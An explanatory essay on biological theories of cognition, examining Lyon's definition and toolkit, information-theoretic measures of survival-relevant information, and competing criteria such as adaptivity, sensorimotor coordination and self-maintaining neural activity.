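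The cue would be useless if every place yielded the same amount. At 1.5 units, the cell would waste 0.1 units an hour looking for good places, and at 0.75, no cue could keep it alive. Information helps only when places differ, the cell can act on the difference, and using the cue takes fewer units than it brings in.

A species also has other ways to cope with a changing world. Fungi, for example, release huge numbers of spores that drift without steering, and the species survives because a few land in suitable places. But those spores still have to respond to moisture or food by germinating, so blind dispersal reduces an organism's need for information without removing it.

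### Measuring the information that matters

Kolchinsky and Wolpert developed a general measure based on the link between information and survival. They start with all the correlations between a system and its surroundings, then imagine scrambling those correlations and ask whether the system becomes less able to go on existing. They call the information that affects its continued existence semantic information, meaning information that has significance for the system itself.

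They apply the test to rocks, hurricanes and birds that hide food. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would be no more likely to crumble within a year. If we moved hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air, they would be in much the same condition an hour later. But if we moved the birds to random places, they could not find their hidden food, and more of them would die. The hurricane is important because it is far from equilibrium but has almost no use for information. The argument for cognition therefore cannot go straight from thermodynamics to information. It also needs the later steps, in which the organism depends on things it can miss and can act differently according to what it detects.

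Most of what a system registers may be useless to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has one bit of information about its food, enough to identify which of two equally likely places contains it, and 1,000 bits about irrelevant features of its surroundings. Only the bit about food counts as semantic information.

Information can be worth more to an organism than the energy used to acquire it. By a generalised form of Landauer's principle, a process that reduces a system's entropy by *n* bits must release at least *n* × *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. Acquiring information often takes work too. But no comparable physical limit applies to the benefit, because a single bit can reveal a large source of energy or a fatal danger. The invented cell uses 0.1 units to get a cue that raises its intake by 0.45.

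In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the measure to a simulated forager. It moves at constant speed, burns fuel at a fixed rate, and turns towards any food within range of its sensor. They made the sensor less accurate by adding noise, η, ranging from 0 (perfect aim) to 1 (a random direction). The forager receives log₂(1/η) bits each time it detects food. At η = 1/8, for example, it receives 3 bits, and its heading is within 22.5 degrees of the food on either side. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels and recorded how long the forager lived.

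A little noise made almost no difference to the forager's expected lifetime, because a forager slightly off course still passes close enough to collect the food. Beyond a critical level of noise, its expected lifetime fell sharply. The result supports the idea that an organism needs only part of the information it could gather. Sowinski and colleagues deliberately chose a middle range of conditions, because the forager was effectively immortal where food was abundant enough and soon died where it was too sparse. The simulation therefore shows how much information a forager needs when information can help, but not how common those conditions are in nature.

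Both studies also depend on a choice of what counts as staying in existence. Sowinski and colleagues use expected lifetime and present it as a standard that comes from the system itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy and acknowledge that the scientist chooses this standard. They note that a human and a rhinoceros both score well on this measure, so a system could score highly while turning into something else. Using lifetime also has a problem. A Pacific salmon uses information to find its home river, where it breeds and dies, so that information would be harmful if measured by lifetime alone. A biologist would say the salmon's behaviour makes sense because its ancestors reproduced that way.

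### Values and expectations with a history

This appeal to ancestors is the main idea of *What Predictive Brains Inherit*, a recent preprint by Gómez-Sena. Many neuroscientists describe the brain as combining its expectations with sensory evidence. Such a model needs initial expectations, called priors, a set of possible actions, and a standard for judging outcomes. Gómez-Sena argues that theorists usually take these for granted, although evolution and development had to produce them. An organism's receptors already limit what it can detect, and its body limits what it can do. It can pursue immediate goals, such as repairing a wound or keeping a chemical's concentration steady, without having survival as a goal, because organisms that did so left descendants.

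Gómez-Sena used a computer model to test whether the idea is coherent. Each simulated individual faces a task that resembles its ancestors' tasks but differs in detail. Selection slowly shapes the starting point that individuals inherit, and learning adjusts it within a lifetime. The inherited starting point came to reflect what the tasks had in common, and it saved individuals about three learning steps on average. Mean fitness, where higher is better, was −1.24 with both inheritance and learning, −1.98 with learning alone, −4.52 with inheritance alone and −7.43 with neither. In a separate comparison, all six populations that could learn reached a set standard within 13 generations, while none of the six that could not learn reached it in 50.

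Gómez-Sena says the model is a check on the logic and provides no evidence about how organisms evolved. It also supports only half of the thesis, by showing how selection can build expectations into an organism. It cannot show where values come from, because the programmer decided what counted as success. To explain values, Gómez-Sena relies on the earlier argument from closure, that some states help a self-producing organism to continue and others disrupt it.

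Gómez-Sena holds that information is meaningful only if the system has the right history. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately avoid this requirement because they want their measure to apply to newly made systems such as protocells and synthetic organisms. Suppose someone assembled an exact copy of a living bacterium from raw chemicals. It would survive by swimming towards sugar, and for Kolchinsky and Wolpert its information about the sugar would be meaningful from the start. For Gómez-Sena it would not be, because the bacterium would lack the necessary history. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's answer seems to describe better what the bacterium needs now, but history is still the best explanation of why ordinary bacteria have such useful preferences.

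### Lyon's principles

Lyon's 2006 article draws on two ways of understanding organisms, as autopoietic systems and as self-organising complex systems, in which order arises from the interaction of many parts. From these she inferred ten principles, the biogenic "family traits", which she meant as constraints on any biological theory of cognition. *Slime mould* (Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues, 2018) lists all ten in slightly different words.

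Several of the principles place cognition within the rest of biology. Complex forms of cognition evolved from simpler ones, cognition helps control the physical and chemical processes that make up the organism, and its biochemical pathways are closely tied to those of other functions. Cognition also helps the organism exchange matter and energy with its surroundings and protects it against random disturbances. It involves telling some states of affairs from others, retaining information for a time, anticipating what comes next, giving features of the surroundings a positive or negative value, and continually assessing whether the organism's needs are being met.

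Lyon's doctoral thesis of the same year expanded the list to seventeen principles. Lyon and Keijzer's summary of the longer list puts more emphasis on the organism's organisation, including its continual self-production, the levels of control within it, and the boundary by which it distinguishes itself from everything else.

Most of these principles are plausible, but they overlap a lot. When Vallverdú and colleagues matched the ten principles to the behaviour of the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, they listed its use of its own trail as a spatial memory under three of them (control, memory and the reduction of randomness). Such overlap is harmless in a set of constraints but would be awkward in a set of tests for separate abilities.

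### From regulation to cognition

The argument gives good reason to believe that organisms need regulation guided by information. Calling this regulation cognition requires a further premise about what the word means. Lyon and Opie supply that premise when they call functions such as integrating information and assessing needs "recognisably cognitive". They recognise these functions partly by their likeness to human ones, which is a reasonable way to choose what to study but does not follow from thermodynamics. Adams, who holds that cognition requires representations with conceptual content, could accept every step about energy and information and still deny that bacteria have cognition.

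Gómez-Sena tries to connect regulation with knowledge through a theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970. As Gómez-Sena reads it, anything that keeps a variable steady against a range of disturbances must embody a model of what causes those disturbances in its own organisation. But the theorem applies to all regulators, including thermostats. Gómez-Sena excludes the thermostat because its standards belong to whoever installed it. That distinction may be sound, but it again comes from the argument about self-production rather than from the theorem.

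Self-production does not seem to be enough either. *The embodied transcendental* describes a mathematical model by Bourgine and Stewart, who used it to question whether autopoiesis and cognition are the same. In the model, a chemical passes through a membrane and reacts inside to form a second substance. The membrane's components speed up this reaction, and as they decay they leave holes, which the second substance repairs. The system maintains itself unless the holes become too many or too large. It meets the definition of autopoiesis, but nothing in this cycle requires it to detect outside conditions and change what it does.

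Vallverdú and colleagues propose regulation as the missing condition, drawing on work by Leonardo Bich and Alvaro Moreno. In this account, a regulating subsystem depends on metabolism to build its parts, but metabolism does not directly determine when it acts. A change outside the cell can trigger the subsystem, which then adjusts the metabolism that sustains it. They contrast this with a cell whose movement follows from the state of its metabolism, so that its surroundings affect its behaviour only by disturbing its chemistry. Lyon and Keijzer argued that their own proposal, the coordination of sensing and movement, would avoid blurring cognition with the processes of life in general, which Maturana and Varela had equated.

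Both proposals add something to the conditions of life. They have to, because we can't use a condition that every organism meets to determine which organisms have cognition. Such a condition might still help us identify a process that occurs in all of them, as respiration does. Biologists can distinguish respiration from reproduction because they can say what it does and which chemical reactions it involves. A universal form of cognition would need an equally specific description.

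Lyon's ten principles do not by themselves separate cognition from other biological functions. Human kidneys control the composition of the blood by keeping some substances and removing others, and they respond to hormones that stay in the bloodstream for a while, so they have memory in Lyon's broad sense. They do less well on anticipation, but so might a simple cell that many biogenic researchers would like to count as cognitive. Lyon can fairly reply that she offered constraints on a theory, not a definition, and she later proposed a definition and a list of capacities. Her principle that cognitive pathways are closely tied to other functions suggests that the boundary will be hard to draw, and that where researchers draw it will depend partly on what they want to explain.

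## Cognition defined by survival, growth and reproduction

Lyon defines cognition by what it does for an organism. In the 2015 version of the definition, from *The cognitive cell*, cognition is the information-handling equipment an organism uses to get to know, value and deal with its surroundings. The equipment serves what Lyon calls existential goals, which an organism must achieve to go on existing as the kind of thing it is. The most basic are survival, growth or thriving, and reproduction.

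Lyon had adapted this wording from a chapter she published in 2014; her changes are in square brackets in the table below. She revised it again in *Of what is "minimal cognition" the half-baked version?* (Lyon, 2020), and Lyon and Cheng repeated that version in 2023.

| Part of the definition | 2015 | 2020, repeated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What Lyon is defining | "Biological cognition" | "Cognition" |
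| What it consists of | "sensory and other information-processing mechanisms" | The same |
| What has it | "an organism" | The same |
| What the mechanisms are for | "becoming familiar with, valuing, and [interacting with] its environment" | "becoming familiar with, valuing, and interacting productively with features of its environment" |
| What this achieves | "existential goals" | "existential needs" |
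| The most basic of these | "survival, [growth or thriving], and reproduction" | "survival/persistence, growth/thriving, and reproduction" |

By 2020 Lyon had dropped the word "biological" and was defining cognition in general rather than one variety of it. She wanted a "phyletically neutral" definition, one that favours no branch of the tree of life. Some researchers had credited bacteria with "minimal cognition", and she objects to the qualifier. She argues that elsewhere in the life sciences, people use such words only for a function that is impaired or one whose evolution they are tracing. Biologists don't call a healthy bacterium's respiration minimal, and Lyon sees no reason to treat its cognition differently.

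### The definition clause by clause

Because the definition begins with mechanisms, cognition is something an organism has, like a digestive system. An animal still has it while asleep. But the word "mechanisms" does not distinguish cognition from the rest of physiology, and Lyon doubts that anyone can separate them neatly even in people. She points out that the immune system takes part in normal memory and learning, and that psychological stress affects metabolism. These examples show that the processes interact, but interacting processes can still be distinct. Physiologists distinguish circulation from breathing even though the heart and lungs constantly affect each other.

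"Becoming familiar with" covers sensing, memory and learning. It requires less than "knowing", since a creature can become familiar with a smell without forming a belief about it. Lyon sometimes writes "re-cognize", which suggests an earlier encounter. When a newly divided bacterium first meets a sugar, the earlier encounters would have to be those of its ancestors, which shaped its receptors.

"Valuing" refers to valence. The same signal can have a different valence at different times, as when an animal learns to avoid a food that once made it ill. Mammals have specialised brain systems for assessing what a signal means for them. Bacteria have no such systems, and Lyon locates valence in the processes that control the cell's response, such as those that bias the rotation of its swimming motors. She also admits that scientists know almost nothing about how bacteria or humans combine signals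 of differing valence with their internal state to produce one response. *Valuing what happens* (2021) describes valence as half of core affect, the foundation of emotion, but the definition doesn't require an organism to feel anything.

"Interacting" includes internal changes as well as movement. *Counting with Cilia* quotes a more concrete wording from the basal cognition literature, which has "exploring, exploiting or evading" in place of "interacting". The word "productively", which Lyon added in 2020, would exclude cognition that turns out badly if we took it literally. A mouse that smells cheese and runs into a trap has interacted unproductively with its environment, but it used its senses and perhaps its memory to get there. The definition works better if "productively" describes what the mechanisms are for, not how each use turns out.

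An organism can have existential goals without having them in mind. Lyon describes motivation, in its broad biological sense, as striving towards implicit goals that arise from the conditions of existence. The word "needs", used later, does not suggest a plan, but it fits reproduction badly because only the lineage needs reproduction. An individual cat will die without food but may live to be twenty without ever having kittens.

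"Thriving" is the vaguest of the goals, and Lyon leaves the list open by calling these three only the most basic. Chis-Ciure and Levin (*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, 2025) adopt her definition but think it emphasises the early phases of cognition. They count finding new problems to solve and a drive towards growth and change among the more advanced capacities, and think the tissues of multicellular organisms already have them.

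### What the goal clause adds

Lyon based her definition on one by the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth. In 1998 Shettleworth defined cognition as the mechanisms animals use to "acquire, process, store, and act on information from the environment", and gave perception, learning, memory and decision making as examples. Many researchers in comparative cognition use this definition, according to *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition*. Shettleworth's 2013 version covers all processes involved in acquiring, storing and using such information, and no longer mentions animals. *On the Chemical Origin of Biological Cognition* attributes to her a version that says "living things" instead of "animals", which shows how easily the definition extends to bacteria.

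Neither version of Shettleworth's definition of cognition mentions a goal. Lyon added one because she thought Shettleworth described the psychological parts of cognition but left out its ecological context, meaning what using information does for an organism that has to stay alive in a particular niche. She places herself in a tradition that includes William James, Jennings and Maturana.

The goal clause helps explain why organisms have cognition and provides a standard for success and failure. On Shettleworth's definition, a bird that remembers where it hid its seeds and a bird that remembers the wrong tree are both storing and using information. Lyon's definition gives us a reason to say that something has gone wrong for the second bird, because it will go hungry.

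A survival clause alone does not exclude all machines. A weather station that measures the wind, stores the readings and sends out storm warnings satisfies Shettleworth's 2013 wording, taken literally. It fails Lyon's, but mainly because it is not an organism. *Autonomous Dynamics in Neural networks* defines a cognitive system partly by its ability to "survive", without requiring an organism, and treats a robot's battery level as the counterpart of an animal's blood sugar.

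Among organisms, the clause excludes any information processing that serves no existential goal. Someone who memorises old railway timetables for fun is using cognition as Shettleworth defines it, but for Lyon to count this as cognition, she would need to explain how it serves survival, thriving or reproduction.

### The toolkit

The definition does not list specific abilities, but Lyon supplies a list separately. She calls it a "basic toolkit", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, and finds at least eight capacities in well-studied bacteria:

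- **Sensing or perception**: recognising features of the surroundings that matter to the organism's existence.
- **Valence**: giving a value to the sum of information about the surroundings, relative to the organism's present state.
- **Behaviour**: adapting by changing position, structure or function.
- **Memory**: retaining information about the immediate past, and possibly the distant past, and adjusting the senses to take account of it.
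- **Learning**: adapting behaviour to past experience, which allows a faster response.
- **Anticipation**: predicting from an early stimulus what is likely to happen next.
- **Signal integration, or decision making**: combining information from several sources.
- **Communication**: interacting profitably with members of the same species, which can include starting collective action.

Some of these descriptions need refining. An animal that stops reacting to a harmless noise has learned something, even though it responds less rather than faster. Lyon does not specify how many of the capacities an organism must have. *Reframing cognition* treats them as parts that researchers can study relatively independently, so an organism could presumably have most of them but lack one.

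Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims point out that researchers based the toolkit on capacities they had already observed in bacteria. Finding the whole toolkit in a bacterium is therefore a weak test of it, and other organisms provide a better one. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, applied a similar list to the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell that can spread over hundreds of square centimetres. Communication was the hardest item to establish. On a strict definition, a signal must have evolved because of its effect on others, and the receiver's response must have evolved too. Reid found no evidence of such signals. The slime mould does respond to trails left by members of its clone, avoiding those of starved members and approaching those of well-fed ones. Reid counts this as communication only in a looser sense that includes any useful cue left by another organism.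 Lyon's phrase "interacting profitably" is broad enough to cover these responses.

The same looseness runs through Lyon's vocabulary, and she sets it out openly in a table of thirteen capacities. For each one she gives a broad biological sense and a narrow human sense. Four of them show the pattern:

| Capacity | Broad biological sense | Narrow human sense |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeping information for any time above zero | Information separated from the stimulus that produced it, such as a recalled fact or a practised skill |
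| Learning | A change in behaviour due to experience | Classical conditioning, or the ability to change the rules that govern behaviour |
| Anticipation | A change in behaviour because one event signals another | An expectation based on past experience, which the individual may be aware of, and planning |
| Normativity | Detecting errors and correcting behaviour | Giving things value according to experience, motivation or convention |

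Some entries in the column of human senses also apply to other animals. Ivan Pavlov discovered classical conditioning in dogs, and a dog that runs to the door at the sound of keys has an expectation based on past experience. Many animals fall somewhere between the two columns.

The broad senses have the opposite problem, because on their own they apply to almost anything. A dented car door, for example, keeps information about a collision for years. Lyon's definition excludes the car door because it covers only mechanisms that an organism has for dealing with its surroundings. It is also easy to confuse the two senses. Evidence that a plant has memory in the broad sense gives us no reason to think that it can recall a particular past event.

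### Thermostats, flames, viruses and spores

A thermostat does not have cognition by Lyon's definition because it is not an organism, although it detects and corrects errors and so has normativity in the broad sense. *2. Valent Representation*, a post on a philosophy blog, analyses control loops in which one internal state both registers that food is low and triggers feeding. Its definition also requires a living creature, because negative feedback loops are common in nature. The argument from self-production gives a reason for excluding the thermostat, which could otherwise seem arbitrary, since no room temperature is good or bad for a thermostat.

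A candle flame is a closer case because it helps to maintain itself. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it and sends hot air upwards, which draws in fresh oxygen. But it lacks cognition because it has no mechanism for detecting a shortage of oxygen and counteracting it. When oxygen runs low, the flame shrinks and goes out.

A **virus** outside a cell has no metabolism and does nothing to keep itself going, so it does not have cognition either. Inside a cell, the answer is less clear. The virus lambda, which infects *E. coli*, either multiplies until the cell bursts or inserts its DNA into the cell's chromosome and stays dormant. The outcome depends partly on how many viruses have entered the cell and how well fed the cell is. That looks like using information to reproduce, but the virus relies on the cell's machinery to do it, and biologists disagree about whether a virus is an organism at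 all. Until they settle that question, Lyon's definition can't be used to decide whether a virus inside a cell has cognition.

A **dormant spore** has cognition under this definition. It neither feeds nor grows, but the definition concerns the mechanisms an organism has, and a spore keeps those that detect when to germinate. It may use some of them while dormant. Lyon and Cheng cite a 2022 article by Kikuchi and colleagues, who reported that a spore's electrochemical potential lets it integrate signals from its surroundings.

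### When survival and reproduction conflict

A sterile worker ant never reproduces, but she has cognition because she uses her senses and memory to find food and get home, which she must do to survive. Her defence of the nest is harder to explain, because attacking a much larger intruder risks her life and gains her no offspring. It does help the queen, usually her mother, to produce more of the worker's siblings, who share many of her genes. The definition covers this behaviour only if an organism's existential goals can include the reproduction of its relatives.

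A salmon that dies spawning also has cognition. Its journey upriver serves reproduction at the expense of survival, and the definition covers it if serving one of the goals is enough. A slime mould faces a similar trade-off when it turns its feeding body into structures that release spores, which Reid says it does when starved or stressed.

If serving one goal is enough, we can say that the salmon has cognition but not how well that cognition works. Evolutionary biologists usually resolve conflicts between survival and reproduction by counting descendants, so survival matters only as far as it leads to more of them. That gives a single standard, but survival and thriving are then no longer goals in their own right. Mules are almost always sterile, so by this standard a mule looking for water would usually be serving no goal, which is a strange conclusion when the mule will die without water.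 Lyon does not rank the three goals.

A cell that destroys itself for the body also raises the question of whether the cell's goals or the body's should count. A human cell with badly damaged DNA can take itself apart in an orderly way, which lowers the risk of cancer. To do so, it detects the damage, combines this information with other signals and acts on the result. These steps match several items in the toolkit, but they destroy the cell's chances of surviving, growing and dividing. If we treat the cell as the organism, this process is not part of its cognition. A cancer cell that ignores the signals and keeps dividing would better meet Lyon's three goals, at least until the patient dies.

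The conclusion changes if the body is the organism. Self-destruction then serves the body's survival, and the cell's mechanisms for it are part of how the body deals with its own condition. This is the more natural reading, because Lyon defines cognition for organisms and a liver cell does not normally live alone. But a biogenic researcher who credits single cells in the body with their own cognition has to explain how a cell can have existential goals and also sophisticated machinery for defeating them.

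### Thought that serves no existential goal

Almost anyone would count doing mathematics for its own sake as cognition. Yet a person who spends an evening on prime numbers is not finding food, avoiding danger or raising children. If cognition had to serve an existential goal on each occasion, little of that evening's thinking would count as cognition.

The obvious reply is that the mathematician is thriving. *Coping and Co-creation* makes more room for this reply by defining cognition as the ability to select behaviour in the service of continued existence (coping) and flourishing (co-creation). But it also ties behaviour to viability, which it explains as an agent's distance from death in terms of probability. An evening of number theory does little to increase that distance, so the mathematician is barely thriving if thriving means being further from death. If thriving instead means doing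 whatever one finds worthwhile, the goal clause no longer excludes any human activity.

A hunger striker presents a harder case, because the strike works against survival. The striker feels hungry, sees the food and refuses it, and may have planned the refusal for weeks. Some strikers hope to improve their own living conditions, which may help them survive in the end. Others are prepared to die for people they have never met. They use memory, anticipation and decision making to bring about an outcome that defeats all three of Lyon's basic goals, and we need to explain why this is still cognition.

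### Three ways to repair the definition

The available repairs to the definition use different readings of "in order to", which draw on a long debate in the philosophy of biology about what it means for a trait to have a function.

One repair treats a trait's function as what past selection favoured it for. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but their function is pumping because that explains why animals with hearts left descendants. Lyon and Keijzer use this reasoning when they write that cognition exists because it contributes substantially to human survival, wellbeing and reproduction. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims likewise describe the toolkit as a set of capacities that natural selection and other evolutionary processes have shaped and maintained. This reading explains the salmon and the ant, whose behaviour spread because it left more copies of the genes involved. It also allows a trait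 to fail at its function, since a blind person's eyes still have the function of seeing.

The drawback is that cognition then depends on history, as meaningful information does for Gómez-Sena, so the bacterium newly assembled from raw chemicals would have no cognition. Researchers also seldom know the selective history of a capacity in detail, and plausible stories are easy to invent, such as that mathematical talent once attracted mates. If the talent was instead a by-product of other abilities, selection did not favour it, and mathematics has no function of its own on this account.

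Another repair treats a function as **a present contribution to self-maintenance**. Lyon and Keijzer also describe cognition as contributing to an organism's persistence and wellbeing. *Coping and Co-creation* borrows a definition of an agent as an autonomous organisation that helps to sustain itself by regulating its dealings with the environment. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* grounds meaning and normativity in the conditions an organism needs to stay viable. On this reading, the newly assembled bacterium has cognition from the start. This reading also lets a biologist test a claim about function by disabling a mechanism and seeing whether the organism copes less well.

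This repair does not easily account for reproduction. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) proposes four criteria for minimal cognition, including that the system keeps its essential internal conditions within viable limits. None of the four mentions reproduction. This omission makes the criteria more consistent, but it also makes the salmon's journey a failure of self-maintenance. We could say that the salmon is maintaining its lineage and the ant her colony, but then the "self" being maintained changes between examples, and we need a rule for choosing it.

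The remaining way to repair the definition is to define cognition by its biological role but allow it other uses. Human hands evolved for grasping and handling things, and they are still hands when they play the piano. In the same way, we could identify cognitive mechanisms by what they do for organisms in general and count whatever a person does with them as cognition. This fits Lyon's wording well, since she defines cognition as mechanisms an organism has *for* certain purposes and doesn't require every use to serve those purposes.

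| Case | Past selection | Present self-maintenance | Biological role with other uses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The salmon's journey | Counts | Counts only if the lineage is part of the "self" | Counts |
| The cell that destroys itself | Counts as part of the body's equipment | Counts if the body is the "self" | Counts as part of the body's equipment |
| Mathematics for its own sake | Counts only where it exercises an ability that selection favoured | Does not count | Counts |
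| The hunger strike | Counts only where it exercises an ability that selection favoured | Does not count | Counts |
| The newly assembled bacterium | Does not count | Counts | Depends on how we identify the role |

Allowing other uses gives the most sensible verdicts, but we still have to identify the biological role, either from past selection or from present self-maintenance, and we inherit some of the difficulties of whichever we choose. The goal clause still explains why organisms have cognitive mechanisms, but it no longer helps us decide whether a particular piece of thinking is cognition. This leaves a gap in the case for restricting cognition to organisms. If the mathematician's reasoning counts although it does nothing to keep her alive, someone can fairly ask why the reasoner has to be alive. Lyon would have to answer that the mechanisms came from a living thing's need to survive,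 which is a claim about their origin.

Demanding so much of a definition may not be worthwhile. Lyon and Cheng think the lack of agreement about which creatures have cognition should embarrass the field. Allen (2017), in *On (not) defining cognition*, had already argued that cognitive scientists have no more reason to be embarrassed than biologists, who cannot define life. He recommends accepting several uses of the word "cognition" and giving up the search for a single natural category. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims compare the search to fighting the Hydra, since every proposed criterion prompts demands for more. They add that the study of how development evolved became productive without an agreed definition of "development".

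Their comparison is persuasive for much everyday research. A biologist can compare how bees and slime moulds retain information without deciding whether a virus is an organism or why a hunger strike counts as cognition. But Lyon and Cheng also claim that all life engages in cognition "by both these definitions", their own and Shettleworth's, and no one can assess that claim without knowing what the definitions include.

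## Whether all living things are cognitive

People who start from biology disagree about whether all living things are cognitive. Lyon and Cheng claim that all life engages in cognition. Some go further and identify cognition with living. Others variously reserve the word for organisms that regulate themselves, use their senses to guide their movement, or have a nervous system. They largely agree about what bacteria, plants and animals do, and disagree about which of these activities to call cognition.

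### Living as cognition

Maturana and Varela gave the broadest answer, that "living as a process is a process of cognition". As Brancazio, Segundo-Ortin and McGivern explain in *Approaching Minimal Cognition*, Varela reasoned that an organism that produces itself has to stay distinct from its surroundings. To do so, it must tell what helps it from what harms it and regulate its exchanges accordingly. Varela thought that telling the two apart was already cognitive. John Stewart titled a 1996 article "Cognition = life". Akagi (2017), in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition*, lists him among the enactivists, who treat cognition as something a whole organism does and sometimes extend it to microbes.

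The claim that living itself is cognition is stronger than Lyon's. She compares cognition to respiration, which every organism carries out along with many other processes. If living itself is cognition, then cell division and digestion are cognition too. Sims argues that even if every organism has some cognition, not everything it does is cognitive.

The bacterium *Buchnera* is an awkward case for the claim that living and cognition are the same. Its ancestors moved into the cells of aphids well over a hundred million years ago, and the aphid now supplies most of what it needs. *Buchnera* cannot swim, and it has lost most of the genes that its free-living relatives use to adjust to changing conditions. It still grows, divides and rebuilds itself, so on Maturana and Varela's view it is as much a cognitive system as a bacterium that swims toward sugar. They could reply that it still has to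 let some molecules in and keep others out, but then "cognition" just means staying alive. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken made this objection in 2006, arguing that if life and cognition always go together, we learn little about what cognition is or how it differs from living.

Identifying one thing with another can tell us a lot. The discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge, for example, led to the lightning rod. To be similarly useful, equating life with cognition would need to explain something about remembering or deciding that we could not learn from knowing that the organism is alive. Stewart himself later doubted that the two are the same. The self-repairing membrane that he and Bourgine modelled was meant to show that a system can produce itself without being cognitive.

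### Regulation near the limits of survival

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, kept the link between life and mind but argued that self-production alone is too weak to support it. A system that merely produces itself either continues or falls apart, and while it continues, none of its states is better or worse for it than any other. Organisms, however, can be hungry, exhausted or ill long before they die.

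Di Paolo calls the missing ingredient adaptivity. An organism can survive only within certain limits, and an adaptive organism responds to whether it is moving towards a limit or away from it. Suppose a cell can survive between 10°C and 40°C, and its temperature is now 37°C. The cell is in more danger if the temperature is rising than if it is falling. A merely robust cell does the same thing in both cases and survives if the temperature happens to stop rising in time. An adaptive cell reacts to the rise before the temperature reaches 40°C, for instance by swimming somewhere cooler.

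This explains better than self-production alone how things can go well or badly for an organism, and it excludes Bourgine and Stewart's membrane. But, like Lyon's ten principles, it also includes a lot of ordinary physiology. When someone moves to the high mountains, their kidneys detect the shortage of oxygen and release a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce more red blood cells. The body has detected a drift towards a limit and corrected it over several weeks, but few people would call that cognition. Someone who wants to exclude the bone marrow could say that cognition begins with what Di Paolo separately calls agency, an organism's regulation of its dealings with its surroundings.

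### Steering by the senses

Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken counted an organism as cognitive only if it has sensorimotor coordination, meaning that it senses its surroundings, moves as a whole, and thereby changes what it senses next. Brancazio and colleagues report that the three researchers compared two things *E. coli* does to feed itself.

*E. coli* prefers glucose but can live on lactose, the sugar in milk. A protein on its DNA normally blocks the genes for digesting lactose, known as the lac operon. When lactose is plentiful and glucose is scarce, the protein comes off and the cell makes the enzymes it needs. Van Duijn and his co-authors regard this switch as a chemical reaction within metabolism. When the bacterium swims toward a higher concentration of sugar, by contrast, it changes its position and so changes what its metabolism has to work with. They call this a second-order process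 because it depends on metabolism but also controls the conditions under which metabolism takes place. They also hold that interaction with the surroundings is part of the cognitive process, not just a source of input to it.

When *E. coli* runs out of glucose, it can make a new enzyme or move to a new place. The difference between these responses is clear, but its importance is less obvious, since both can solve the problem and both depend on detecting what is there. A year later, Keijzer and Lyon counted both as adaptive behaviour.

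Plants make it harder to say which living things are cognitive. The philosopher John Haugeland supposed that a "super-sunflower" would have cognitive capacities if it could follow the sun's direction without sunlight. Akagi (2021), in *Cognition as the sensitive management of an agent's behavior*, cites Paco Calvo's argument that the mallow *Lavatera cretica* is such a plant, since it orients towards the sun even after the sun has been hidden for several days. Many plant movements are also a kind of growth, which makes it difficult to separate movement from metabolism.

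Some non-living things steer rather well. In 2010 Lagzi and colleagues put oil drops into a maze containing a chemical gradient, and the drops found the shortest way through. *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition* discusses other self-propelled materials that avoid obstacles, exchange signals and coordinate in groups. Van Duijn and colleagues' criterion excludes all of these because it requires the coordination to build on a living metabolism, so it depends on being alive as well as on steering. McGivern, whose article Brancazio and colleagues summarise, finds it hard to justify calling organisms genuinely cognitive and non-living systems mere models, and would not restrict the field to living things. The argument from self-production offers a justification for the distinction, since a drop loses nothing by taking a wrong turn.

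### A nervous system that maintains itself

Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno think that a creature can seem cognitive from its behaviour without having cognition. In their 2006 article *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive*, they criticise definitions based on behaviour and look instead at how activity inside the organism is organised.

Barandiaran and Moreno apply the logic of self-production to the nervous system. Chemical processes in metabolism keep one another going, and patterns of sensing and moving in a nervous system can do something similar, each staying stable partly because the others do. When something disturbs one pattern, the rest adjust. Someone with a sprained ankle, for instance, changes their stride, then their balance and where they look, until a new way of walking settles in. An animal builds up this web of dependencies as it develops and has to preserve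 it, and Barandiaran and Moreno define cognition as the regulation that does so. They also give emotion a role, because the processes that regulate the body help to form and adjust the neural patterns, which keeps cognition connected to survival without making the two the same.

On this view, neurons matter because their patterns of activity can form and dissolve quickly without directly altering the chemistry that keeps the animal alive. A bacterium has much less of this freedom. Brancazio and colleagues explain that its steering would count only as cognitive-like behaviour, because cognition also requires being able to sustain and reorganise a repertoire of behaviours.

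Organisms that learn without neurons are a problem for Barandiaran and Moreno's account. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims point out that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* and the single-celled *Stentor coeruleus* both learn to ignore a harmless stimulus. Barandiaran and Moreno can reply that weakening one response is much less than reorganising a repertoire. That is reasonable, but it makes the organisation the criterion for cognition and neurons only the best-known way to achieve it. Some animals with simple nervous systems might then fail the test, and an organism without neurons could in principle pass it.

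### Five organisms compared

The table applies the four criteria to five organisms. Some entries are inferences because those who proposed the criteria did not discuss every case.

| Organism | Living is cognition | Adaptive regulation | Sensorimotor coordination | Self-maintaining neural activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, if it regulates itself as *E. coli* does | Yes, if it can steer | No |
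| Rooted plant | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether growing and turning leaves count | No |
| Sponge | Yes | Yes | Doubtful in an adult, which stays put but can contract its body | No |
| Jellyfish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on how far its nerve net can reorganise its behaviour |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using adaptive regulation as the criterion for cognition gives almost the same results as equating cognition with life, because nearly every organism studied regulates itself. The two views differ mainly on cases such as *Buchnera* and on self-producing chemical systems that someone might build in a laboratory.

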